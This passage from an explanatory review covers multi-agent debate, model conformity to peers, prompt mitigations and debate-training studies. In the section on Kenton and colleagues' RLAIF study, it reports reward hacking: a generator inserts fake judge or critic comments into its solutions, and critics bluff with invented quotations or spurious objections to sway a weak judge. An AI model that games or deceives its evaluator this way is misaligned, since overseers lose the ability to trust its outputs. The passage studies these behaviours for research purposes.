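| Three wrong, one correct | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four wrong | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| Four wrong, claiming certainty | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| Four wrong, with a brief reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

Peers were less persuasive when they claimed to be certain. Giving a brief reason made them slightly more persuasive on average, which Hussain and Nielbo interpret as a sign that models treat reasons as evidence. But the only reason peers gave was that their answer fitted "the standard interpretation", which they could say about any answer. Giving this reason also increased conformity in just 14 of the 23 models on MMLU.

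Individual models varied widely around these averages. On MMLU, their conformity to four wrong peers ranged from 1.8% to 83.7%. More accurate models conformed less, but conformity had no relation to model size. Answers that a model also kept against one wrong peer are less likely to be lucky guesses. Among those answers, conformity to four wrong peers was lower, at 14.7% on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA.

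Hussain and Nielbo then tested six mitigations, each against wrong peers and against correct ones:

- *Devil's advocate*: one of the four peers breaks with the others and gives a wrong answer of its own.
- *Question distillation*: the model should focus on the question and the facts, and ignore how the peers framed their answers.
- *Empowered persona*: the model is a confident, independent expert and should not defer to other assistants merely because they agree.
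- *Reflection*: the model should reconsider the question on its merits before answering.
- *Anchored reconsideration*: the model should not change its answer to match the others unless it can identify a specific reason why they are right.
- *Reasoning first*: the model should work through the question step by step and then answer.

Zhu and colleagues proposed the devil's advocate and question distillation. Weng and colleagues proposed the persona and reflection, and Hussain and Nielbo added the other two. The persona and anchored reconsideration come closest to forbidding concession.

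| Mitigation | MMLU resistance | MMLU receptivity | GPQA resistance | GPQA receptivity | SimpleQA resistance | SimpleQA receptivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 59.6% | 41.1% | 70.0% | 17.8% | 94.3% |
| Devil's advocate | 76.4% | 55.9% | 40.3% | 66.3% | 17.9% | 93.3% |
| Question distillation | 80.0% | 53.8% | 44.9% | 64.6% | 19.6% | 93.7% |
| Empowered persona | 79.4% | 50.1% | 49.1% | 59.2% | 23.2% | 87.9% |
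| Reflection | 82.8% | 44.3% | 49.4% | 54.0% | 27.8% | 86.3% |
| Anchored reconsideration | 79.8% | 48.9% | 45.7% | 58.8% | 22.9% | 88.7% |
| Reasoning first | 77.5% | 61.8% | 45.8% | 60.0% | 23.7% | 86.9% |

Reflection gave the largest increase in resistance on all three sets. On MMLU, it raised resistance by 7.9 points and lowered receptivity by 15.3. The MMLU results without reasoning lie close to a straight line:

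resistance ≈ 104 − 0.48 × receptivity (both in per cent).

Each additional point of resistance therefore came with a loss of about two points of receptivity. Hussain and Nielbo call this line a frontier. The line is fitted to only six averages, but the two rates also moved in opposite directions within 22 of the 23 models on MMLU, and within all 23 on the other sets. Question distillation did slightly better on MMLU than the line predicts, raising resistance by 5.1 points and lowering receptivity by 5.8.

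The trade-off arises because a correct group and a wrong group look the same in the prompt. An instruction can change how much weight the model gives its peers, but it adds no information about whether they are right. Anchored reconsideration was meant to avoid this by asking for a specific reason, but on MMLU it still reduced receptivity by twice as much as it increased resistance.

The setup gave that instruction little chance to work. On multiple-choice questions, almost every model had to answer with a single letter, so it couldn't write down a reason. The anchored reconsideration prompt also told the model not to change its first answer but didn't include that answer. Debaters normally see their previous answers and explain their new ones, so the trade-off may be less steep in real debates, though Hao and colleagues found one there too.

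Reasoning first was the only mitigation that raised both rates on MMLU, although neither increase was statistically clear. It gave a receptivity of 61.8%, at which the line predicts a resistance of 74.2%, but the models reached 77.5%. The benefit came from 20 subjects, such as mathematics and physics, in which a model can usually derive the answer. In these subjects, resistance rose from 70.7% to 77.9% and receptivity from 62.9% to 72.5%. Neither rate changed much in the other 37 subjects, which depend mainly on recall. Hussain and Nielbo divided the subjects after seeing the general pattern, but a rater who knew nothing about the study classified 56 of the 57 the same way.

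They conclude that reasoning gives a model evidence that doesn't depend on its peers. But reasoning may also have helped the models solve more questions. The models first answered without step-by-step reasoning, so a model that then reasons might correct a mistake on its own, and the experiment would count this as receptivity. Having the models reason about the same questions without peers would show how many corrections depended on the peers.

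### When standing firm pays

Whether a mitigation raises total accuracy depends on who is usually right when the model and its peers disagree. If the model starts out right in a share w of these disputes and the peers are right in the rest, its accuracy afterwards is

w × resistance + (1 − w) × receptivity.

The table applies the MMLU rates for reflection to 100 disputes with a unanimous group.

| Disputes in which the model starts out right | Correct at the end, no mitigation | Correct at the end, reflection |
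|---|---|---|
| 20 | 63 | 52 |
| 50 | 67 | 64 |
| 66 | 70 | 70 |
| 80 | 72 | 75 |

Reflection helps only if the model is right in more than about 66% of the disputes. For question distillation, the threshold is about 53%. These figures assume that resistance and receptivity stay the same whatever the mix of disputes.

A single model that faces four agreeing peers will often fall below these thresholds. Suppose five equally able models each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly and make independent mistakes. When four of them agree and the fifth disagrees, the fifth is almost always wrong. Real models share many mistakes, so peers agree on a wrong answer more often than this calculation implies. Telling a model to stand firm makes most sense when its peers are less able, repeat one another's errors, or are trying to mislead it.

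### Acting a disagreement and having one

A debater with an assigned side is not supposed to accept corrections, so forbidding it to concede doesn't remove any openness it needs. Carro and colleagues told their debaters that they could not concede. The debate may still help the judge less if a model that only plays an opponent argues less usefully than one that really disagrees.

*Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth et al., 2001) found that groups of people produced more and better solutions when a member sincerely disagreed than when someone played devil's advocate. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (Han and Martelaro, 2026) describes earlier research in which people assigned this role struggled to argue for points they didn't believe, and offered superficial or less persuasive objections. Since people also argue weakly when told to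 disagree, RLHF cannot be the only possible cause of weak advocacy.

The evidence about models is indirect. In Hussain and Nielbo's experiment, three peers gave the same wrong answer and a fourth dissented. Conformity on MMLU was 15.3% when the fourth gave the correct answer, compared with 22.8% when all four gave the same wrong answer. Breaking the group's unanimity was not enough to help. When the fourth gave a different wrong answer, as the devil's advocate does, average resistance hardly changed, and it fell in 14 of the 23 models.

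This comparison concerns the dissenter's correctness rather than its sincerity, since scripted peers have no beliefs. Correctness and sincerity are related, though. A model that objects only when it finds a problem will object more often to wrong answers than to correct ones, provided it has some knowledge of the subject, while a model told to object will do so equally often to both. Sincere dissent could therefore be more useful because it is more common when the answer is wrong, even if a role-played objection to the same answer would be argued just as well.

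It is still unclear whether sincere objections are also better argued. Carro and colleagues' results on arguing against a belief were mixed, and Elasky and colleagues' study did not include a critic that always had to object. To test this directly, researchers could ask one model that accepts an answer and another that rejects it to each argue against the answer, then give both arguments to the same judge.

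Role-played objections can still be useful to people. Han and Martelaro asked 45 design students to improve a city website for reporting problems such as potholes. After a first draft, some students reflected alone, some read a guide to conflicts between the people affected, and some received deliberately adversarial objections from an AI agent. Students with the guide or the agent reported reconsidering more, and made more improvements, than those who reflected alone. Students with the agent also produced and discarded more ideas than those with the guide. The guide therefore provided much of the benefit, and the study did not include a sincere critic for comparison.

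### A test for real opposition

A prompt can keep two debaters on opposing sides without making either look for the other's mistakes. According to *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025), agents made to compete send misleading messages to win, while agents that seek consensus filter out informative disagreement. The opposition is real if it exposes errors that the judge would otherwise miss. A high rate of disagreement or a low rate of silent agreement doesn't show that this is happening.

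To test this, an experimenter needs a set of answers and must know which are correct, but the judge must not. The judge first assesses the answers without an opponent, and the experimenter keeps the ones it accepts, some of which will be wrong. The judge then reassesses these after reading an opponent's case. The *catch rate* is the share of the wrong answers it now rejects, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of the correct answers it now rejects.

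Suppose the judge has accepted 100 answers, of which 70 are correct and 30 are wrong. One prompt produces confident objections to everything, and the judge then rejects 40% of both kinds, or 12 wrong answers and 28 correct ones. Another prompt produces objections that point to actual flaws, and the judge rejects 40% of the wrong answers but only 10% of the correct ones, or the same 12 wrong answers and 7 correct ones. Both opponents argued against all 100 answers, so they would score the same on a count of disagreements.

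Attributing the difference to the prompt requires two more control conditions. In one, the judge reassesses the accepted answers with no opponent, because some of its verdicts would change anyway. In the other, the judge reads a case from an opponent given the ordinary prompt, which shows how many more errors the judge catches with the new instruction than in a normal debate.

The experimenter can then check what persuaded the judge by replacing each objection with a general statement of disagreement of the same length. If the judge still catches as many errors, it was responding to the presence of an objection rather than its content. For some tasks, the experimenter can test the objection directly, for example by running a program on the input where the critic claims it fails.

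The critics that helped the judge in Elasky and colleagues' study nearly pass this test, since they exposed wrong solutions and did little to undermine correct ones. But they were free to agree with a solution, so the result provides little evidence about prompts that require disagreement.

A prompt that works with one model also needs to be tested with others, on questions that weren't used to choose it. The 90% agreement setting that Smit and colleagues selected for GPT-3.5 also worked well with GPT-4, but not with Mixtral, an open model from another developer.

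## Training models to argue an assigned side

Prompting a model to oppose another model doesn't change its habits, but training can, by making it more likely to use the kinds of argument that convince a judge. Irving and colleagues designed debate in 2018 as a training method, although most later experiments used it only with models that were already trained. In debate training, a model that hedges, refuses or concedes will usually convince the judge less often than one that argues its case, so it gets less reward.

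Training can also help show whether the wrong side held back in earlier experiments. If it did, training both sides to win should increase its effort more than the correct side's and make the judge less accurate.

### An early attempt at Anthropic

Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, trained versions of Claude 2, a model long since superseded. The questions came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset with long passages, and were cut down to two answer options each. Only the debaters, not the judge, could read the passage. A separate copy of the model argued for each answer. Neither copy saw the other's argument, because models in earlier attempts at Anthropic had failed to engage with their opponents. Before starting, Radhakrishnan checked that the model would argue reasonably for wrong answers rather than refuse.

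The judge was another language model, which scored each answer. The reward for arguing for answer A was A's score minus B's, and the reward for arguing for B was the reverse. Neither reward depended on which answer was correct. At first, each argument also received a bonus from a preference model, another name for the reward model in RLHF. Training without the bonus gave similar results, so the preference model doesn't seem to have held the debaters back. However, the debaters were trained from a finished assistant, so they started with any reluctance its earlier training had caused.

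Later versions of the debater beat earlier ones. Radhakrishnan read about 30 debates without knowing which version had written them and found that the arguments had generally improved. But stronger debaters didn't clearly make the judge more accurate. Accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% only when Radhakrishnan also trained the judge on the correct answers. A judge that received the same training but saw no arguments stayed at about 67%, so the trained judge had become better at using the debate. The trained judge's accuracy was still much lower when one debater was stronger than the other.

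### The self-play loop

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, were the first to report that training debaters made a judge more accurate. They also used QuALITY and hid the story from the judge. Their debater was Llama-3-8B, a small open model that others have since far surpassed, and their judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which they had trained on human verdicts from earlier debates. Without that training, the judge agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time.

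The debater's training had five steps:

1. The model learned to imitate speeches by the human debaters in Michael and colleagues' study and the GPT-4 debaters in Khan and colleagues' study.
2. Two copies then debated a question, one defending the correct answer and the other the most tempting wrong one. The experimenters chose one copy as the learner, and it practised each side of each question equally often.
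3. Each time the learner spoke, the experimenters generated two versions of its speech and continued the debate from both. With two turns each, this produced four complete debates.
4. The judge reported how confident it was in the learner's answer at the end of each debate. A speech's reward r was the average confidence over the debates that followed from it.
5. The experimenters trained the model to favour the better speech in each pair, then repeated the process with new debates.

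The last step used a variant of *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a method that adjusts a model directly from pairs of better and worse responses. Ordinary DPO uses only which response won, while this variant also uses the size of the difference. It sets a target for how strongly the model should prefer speech 0 to speech 1:

P(0 preferred to 1) = σ(γ(r₀ − r₁)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Arnesen and colleagues set γ to 7 for debate. If one speech leaves the judge 60% confident in the learner's answer and the other leaves it 40% confident, the target is σ(7 × 0.2), or 0.80. If the figures are 51% and 49%, the target is only 0.53, so the pair hardly changes the model.

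Both speeches in a pair defend the same answer, so a speech for the wrong answer only has to be better than another speech for that answer to be preferred. The model can therefore learn as much from arguing the wrong side as the right one. This comparison also penalises hedging, but only when one speech hedges less than the other. If a model refused every time, neither speech would be better, which is one reason to start by training it to imitate debaters who do argue.

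### More evidence, but little sign of rebuttal

Before self-play, the model won an estimated 31% of debates against the versions saved during training. The fully trained model won 67%, and it beat the starting version 82.5% of the time. The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate in debates between two copies of the fully trained model than in debates between two copies of the starting version.

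The trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story. This may explain why the judge benefited here but did not clearly benefit in Radhakrishnan's experiment, where the amount of quotation stayed about the same. Quotations are the part of an argument that a judge without the story can rely on, and the side defending the correct answer should have more good quotations to choose from.

The researchers trained consultants in the same way. The judge accepted their answers about 50% of the time after training, up from 36%, but didn't become more accurate. The consultants seemed to quote less as training went on, though this trend was barely significant, and 98% of the quoted material in their second speeches had already appeared in their first. They had probably learned what worked on one particular judge. Across different versions of the consultant, win rates with the trained judge and with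 an untrained GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.51, compared with 0.98 for the debater.

The experiment also included the double consultancy described earlier. In another version, the judge assessed the two consultants separately, and the experimenters averaged the results.

| What the judge read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately | 72% |
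| A consultant for each answer, read together | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

Seven points of the nine-point accuracy gap between a single consultant and a debate appeared without any exchange between the two sides. The other two may come from differences in how the debaters and consultants were trained rather than from rebuttal. Judges were as accurate after one-turn debates, in which neither side could reply, as after two-turn debates. The trained debaters wrote what looked like rebuttals, but Arnesen and colleagues found little evidence that these affected the verdict.

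Training made the models better at arguing for both answers, but not clearly better at criticizing each other. The rise in accuracy is limited evidence against the idea that judges do well only because the false side holds back, since the starting version had already learned to imitate committed debaters and may have lost much of its reluctance before the first measurement. Training may also have increased the advantage of defending the true answer by teaching both sides to use the text. An experimenter could separate these effects by having an ordinary model and a trained one defend the same wrong answers against the same opponent.

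In *InspireDebate*, Wang and colleagues also trained debaters on both sides with DPO, but used their own debate score instead of a judge's verdict to choose the preferred arguments.

### A critic that shares a model with its opponent

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, uses the most capable models in this line of work so far, but doesn't assign them answers. It studies reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a language model replaces human raters and its verdicts supply the reward. *Reward hacking* is learning to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task better.

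A single model, in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both generator and critic. The generator wrote solutions to competition-style mathematics problems, and the critic, given a different prompt, read each solution and wrote a critique. The judge, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read both texts and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. It did not change during training. The generator's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remainder. With six favourable votes out of eight, for example, the generator received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The experimenters used the results from both roles to update the shared model. They knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

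| Training | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Generator and judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Generator, critic and judge | 74.7% |
| Generator rewarded for correct answers, no judge | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on the correct answers. The two-point difference is small, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics overstate its certainty by treating several attempts at one problem as independent. They put more weight on the finding that, as training continued past the peak, accuracy fell without a critic but stayed near its highest level with one. That stability matters because a developer who doesn't know the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

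They measured reward hacking with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which compares the judge's verdicts with the truth:

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FN are the numbers of correct solutions that the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN are the numbers of wrong solutions that it accepts and rejects. An MCC of 1 means perfect judgment, and 0 means the judge's verdicts are unrelated to the truth. In an invented example, a judge accepts 63 of 70 correct solutions and 6 of 30 wrong ones, which gives an MCC of 0.69. The generator then learns to make wrong solutions convincing, and the judge accepts all 70 correct solutions and 27 of the wrong ones. The generator's reward rises from 0.69 to 0.97, while the judge's MCC falls from 0.69 to 0.27.

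This is roughly what happened without a critic. The generator began to insert fake comments from the judge or the critic into its solutions, and by 30% of the way through training about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the generator did not learn to insert such comments, and the MCC stayed stable for much longer.

Slower learning may account for part of the delay in reward hacking. To keep training with two roles stable, the experimenters cut the learning rate to a quarter and trained the generator on only half of each batch. A run without a critic at the same slow pace would be a useful control.

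### What the reward did to the critic's instructions

In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote much longer responses and won on almost all problems, because the judge was biased towards length. The generator learns nothing when the critic always wins, since correct and wrong solutions then get the same reward. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this, although at 150 words the critic grew more aggressive and sometimes dominated. Kenton and colleagues think that players will exploit the judge by default unless something restricts them. However, a critic limited to 150 words may not have enough space to explain a subtle error.

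They also compared two prompts for the critic. The "Honest Broker" prompt told it to confirm correct solutions and to point out an error only if it changed the answer, and described misleading the judge as a failure of the critic's role. The "Incentive-Aligned" prompt told it to give the strongest evidence against the solution. If the critic found no error, it had to direct the judge to the part most worth checking, without saying that the solution was correct.

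Training made the critic behave alike under both prompts. It often conceded early on but rarely did by the end. It pointed out steps that the generator really had skipped, and it also quibbled over the wording of the problem, though these quibbles seldom won a majority of the judge's votes. The reward explains the change, because when the critic confirms a correct solution, the judge votes for the generator and the critic earns close to nothing. Of the experiments described so far, this is the clearest case of training that removes concession. But it also removed honest concessions, and only one of the four main debate runs used a prompt other than Honest Broker.

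Training on the reward also overrode an instruction to give wrong answers. When the experimenters gave the generator this instruction, its accuracy started much lower but rose to about the same peak as usual. The generator had learned to ignore the instruction, presumably because it could convince the judge more easily with correct solutions. However, a critic prompted to mislead a weakened judge kept misleading it, which made the judge's verdicts less accurate. Kenton and colleagues call prompting a fairly mild test, because a model that had learned to deceive in earlier training might not change so easily.

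The generator's recovery is encouraging, but it also reveals a risk for assigned-side debate. The experimenters had in effect assigned the generator a false answer, and rewarding it for convincing the judge led it to abandon that answer. Training a model to persuade keeps it arguing its assigned side only if the reward depends on that side. In the experiments with QuALITY, a debater could not gain by switching sides, because its reward was the judge's confidence in the answer it had to defend.

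The critic in this study attacks whatever the generator wrote and has no assigned answer to defend. It can win with truthful criticism when the generator is wrong. When the generator is right, as it was on about three-quarters of the new problems at its peak, the critic has to attack a correct solution, but it only needs to raise doubts and doesn't have to argue for a particular false answer. The result is therefore only indirect evidence of whether training can make a model argue well for a claim it can identify as false.

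### Rebuttals and a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals made no difference for the untrained debaters they studied. In the 2026 training study, letting the generator reply to the critique still brought no benefit with the standard judge, although the model soon became better than that judge at solving the problems.

A reply did help once the experimenters weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than fifty words. The judge's verdicts were then most reliable with both a critique and a reply, less reliable with only a critique, and least reliable with neither. With only a critique, the critic often bluffed by inventing quotations, and the judge was easily swayed. When the generator could answer, the judge returned to the mathematics, even though the generator's replies relied on capital letters and accusations. Rebuttal may matter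 most for a judge that can't check the critic's claims itself, but rebuttals did little for the QuALITY judges even though they could not read the story either.

In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic for leading the judge to the right verdict, whether that meant supporting the solution or attacking it. The critic improved only slowly. The same model could learn to tell correct solutions from wrong ones when rewarded for its own classifications, so being able to recognize the right verdict was not enough to convince this judge of it.

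### Critics that learn spurious objections

Critics come to attack correct solutions because honest criticism brings less reward as the generator improves. If a share p of the generator's solutions are correct and the judge is always right, the critic's average reward is 1 − p, which is 0.25 when p is 0.75 and only 0.05 when p is 0.95. The critic can get more only through spurious criticism that leads the judge to reject correct solutions.

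Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time, also with mathematics problems and a weaker judge. As Kenton and colleagues describe it, the generator became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious critiques, so reward hacking got worse during training. Kenton and colleagues think the two experiments had different results because of task difficulty. The model Wells and colleagues used, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen, could already solve most of the problems and assess most of the solutions. Kenton and colleagues suspect that Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens for this reason.

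The calculation supports this explanation, since a critic facing mostly correct solutions has few real errors to find. But Kenton and colleagues saw the same failure on harder problems, in their runs without a word limit. The two experiments also used different judges, so task difficulty can't fully explain the failure. Running the same problems with and without a word limit, at several levels of difficulty, would show how much the limit and the difficulty each contribute.

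According to both studies, a generator can improve even while its critic misleads the judge. If the judge accepts 40% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, it makes many mistakes, but correct solutions still receive more reward on average than wrong ones. The generator stops learning only when the critic wins regardless of what the generator wrote.

Gould and colleagues (2026) approximated training with less compute by using best-of-N selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of several responses, as Khan and colleagues had done. According to Kenton and colleagues, Gould and colleagues found that adding a critic improved accuracy but optimising the critic added little. Kenton and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite, that the critic has to train alongside the generator, because in their preliminary runs a critic that didn't learn was no better than no critic.

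The difference in methods may explain the disagreement. Best-of-N selection can only choose among responses that a model already writes, so the generator's responses stay close to what an untrained critic can handle. Over many steps of reinforcement learning, a generator can develop new tricks that a fixed critic may fail to expose. But the fixed critics in the preliminary runs were separate models, so they may also have been less suited to the task.

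A panel of judges might be harder for debaters to exploit than a single judge. Carro and colleagues tested panels of three to seven models on finished debates, and none of their ways of combining verdicts significantly improved accuracy for model judges. They did not train debaters against these panels, so they did not directly test whether panels are harder to exploit.

### Training a model when to concede

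In free-answer debate, a model should sometimes concede, and rewarding it only for winning would discourage this. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, trained models to do both. Prompts that improved one had mostly worsened the other, but training can use questions with known answers to reward whichever is right in each case.

Two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, discussed trivia questions for up to four turns. At each turn, the model speaking wrote several replies under different prompts, some telling it to persuade in a particular way and others to accept or resist persuasion. The conversation continued from each reply, which produced a tree. Each reply y received the score

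s(y) = correct(y) + the sum of s over the replies that directly follow y,

where correct(y) is 1 if the reply gives the right answer and 0 otherwise. A correct reply followed by two correct ones scores 3 if the conversation ends there. "I disagree" can therefore score well without containing an answer, if it leads to correct answers later.

The researchers then paired replies that gave different answers at the same point in a conversation, and used DPO to train models to prefer the higher-scoring one. Some pairs rewarded standing firm and others rewarded accepting a correction. *Persuasion-balanced training* used equal numbers of both, while other versions used only one kind. The table gives each model's resistance, followed by its receptivity, on new trivia conversations.

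| Training | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3% / 65.6% | 27.1% / 59.2% | 54.5% / 61.5% |
| Accepting only | 20.9% / 62.6% | 27.6% / 57.4% | 41.7% / 66.2% |
| Resisting only | 64.7% / 22.4% | 54.7% / 19.4% | 50.7% / 13.7% |
| Balanced | 53.0% / 59.2% | 61.7% / 60.2% | 80.4% / 68.7% |

Training only to resist made the models stubborn, though it didn't raise resistance in the largest model, which stopped answering questions in some runs. Balanced training greatly increased resistance in all three models. Receptivity rose clearly in the largest, hardly changed in the 8-billion-parameter Llama and fell somewhat in Mistral. Unlike the prompts, balanced training could make a model more resistant without making it much less receptive.

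Balanced training also stopped the largest model from losing accuracy when a user merely expressed doubt. Before training, the reply "I don't think so. Are you sure?" lowered its accuracy from 73.1% to 40.1%. After training, its accuracy stayed at about 73%.

Before balanced training, the result of debates between the large and small Llamas depended on which was listed first. Both models answered independently, but the one listed first was then the first to read the other's answer and respond, so it was the first to be swayed. Balanced training of the large model made the order matter much less and raised average accuracy from 71.7% to about 74%. But when the large model went first, it still ended 2.1 points below what it scored alone.

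The trained models seem to have learned to compare answers more than arguments. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could predict with 95.9% accuracy whether the 8-billion-parameter Llama would change its answer, using only the probabilities it gave to its current answer and to the alternative. How confident the other model sounded made no significant difference. Comparing answers this way protects a model from giving in to mere insistence, but it helps only if the model already gives the right answer a reasonable probability. A sound argument for an answer it rates as unlikely might still fail, and the experiment doesn't pair correct answers with bad arguments to test for this.

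Newer work trains models on the whole group conversation. *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (2025) compares prompting with two kinds of training. The first trains the model to imitate correct responses to examples that contain its peers' answers, its own earlier responses and the group's history. The second uses reinforcement learning to reward good reasoning under the same social pressure.

*The Value of Variance* (2026) rewards each model in a free-answer debate for correct answers and penalises it for contradicting itself, conflicting with its peers or having low confidence. In debates that had broken down, this training raised accuracy by more than 25% over earlier methods of training several models together. The penalty for conflict has the opposite effect to debate training, since a model can avoid it by agreeing with its peers. Only the reward for correct answers stops the group from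 settling on a shared mistake, so the method needs questions whose answers the trainer already knows.
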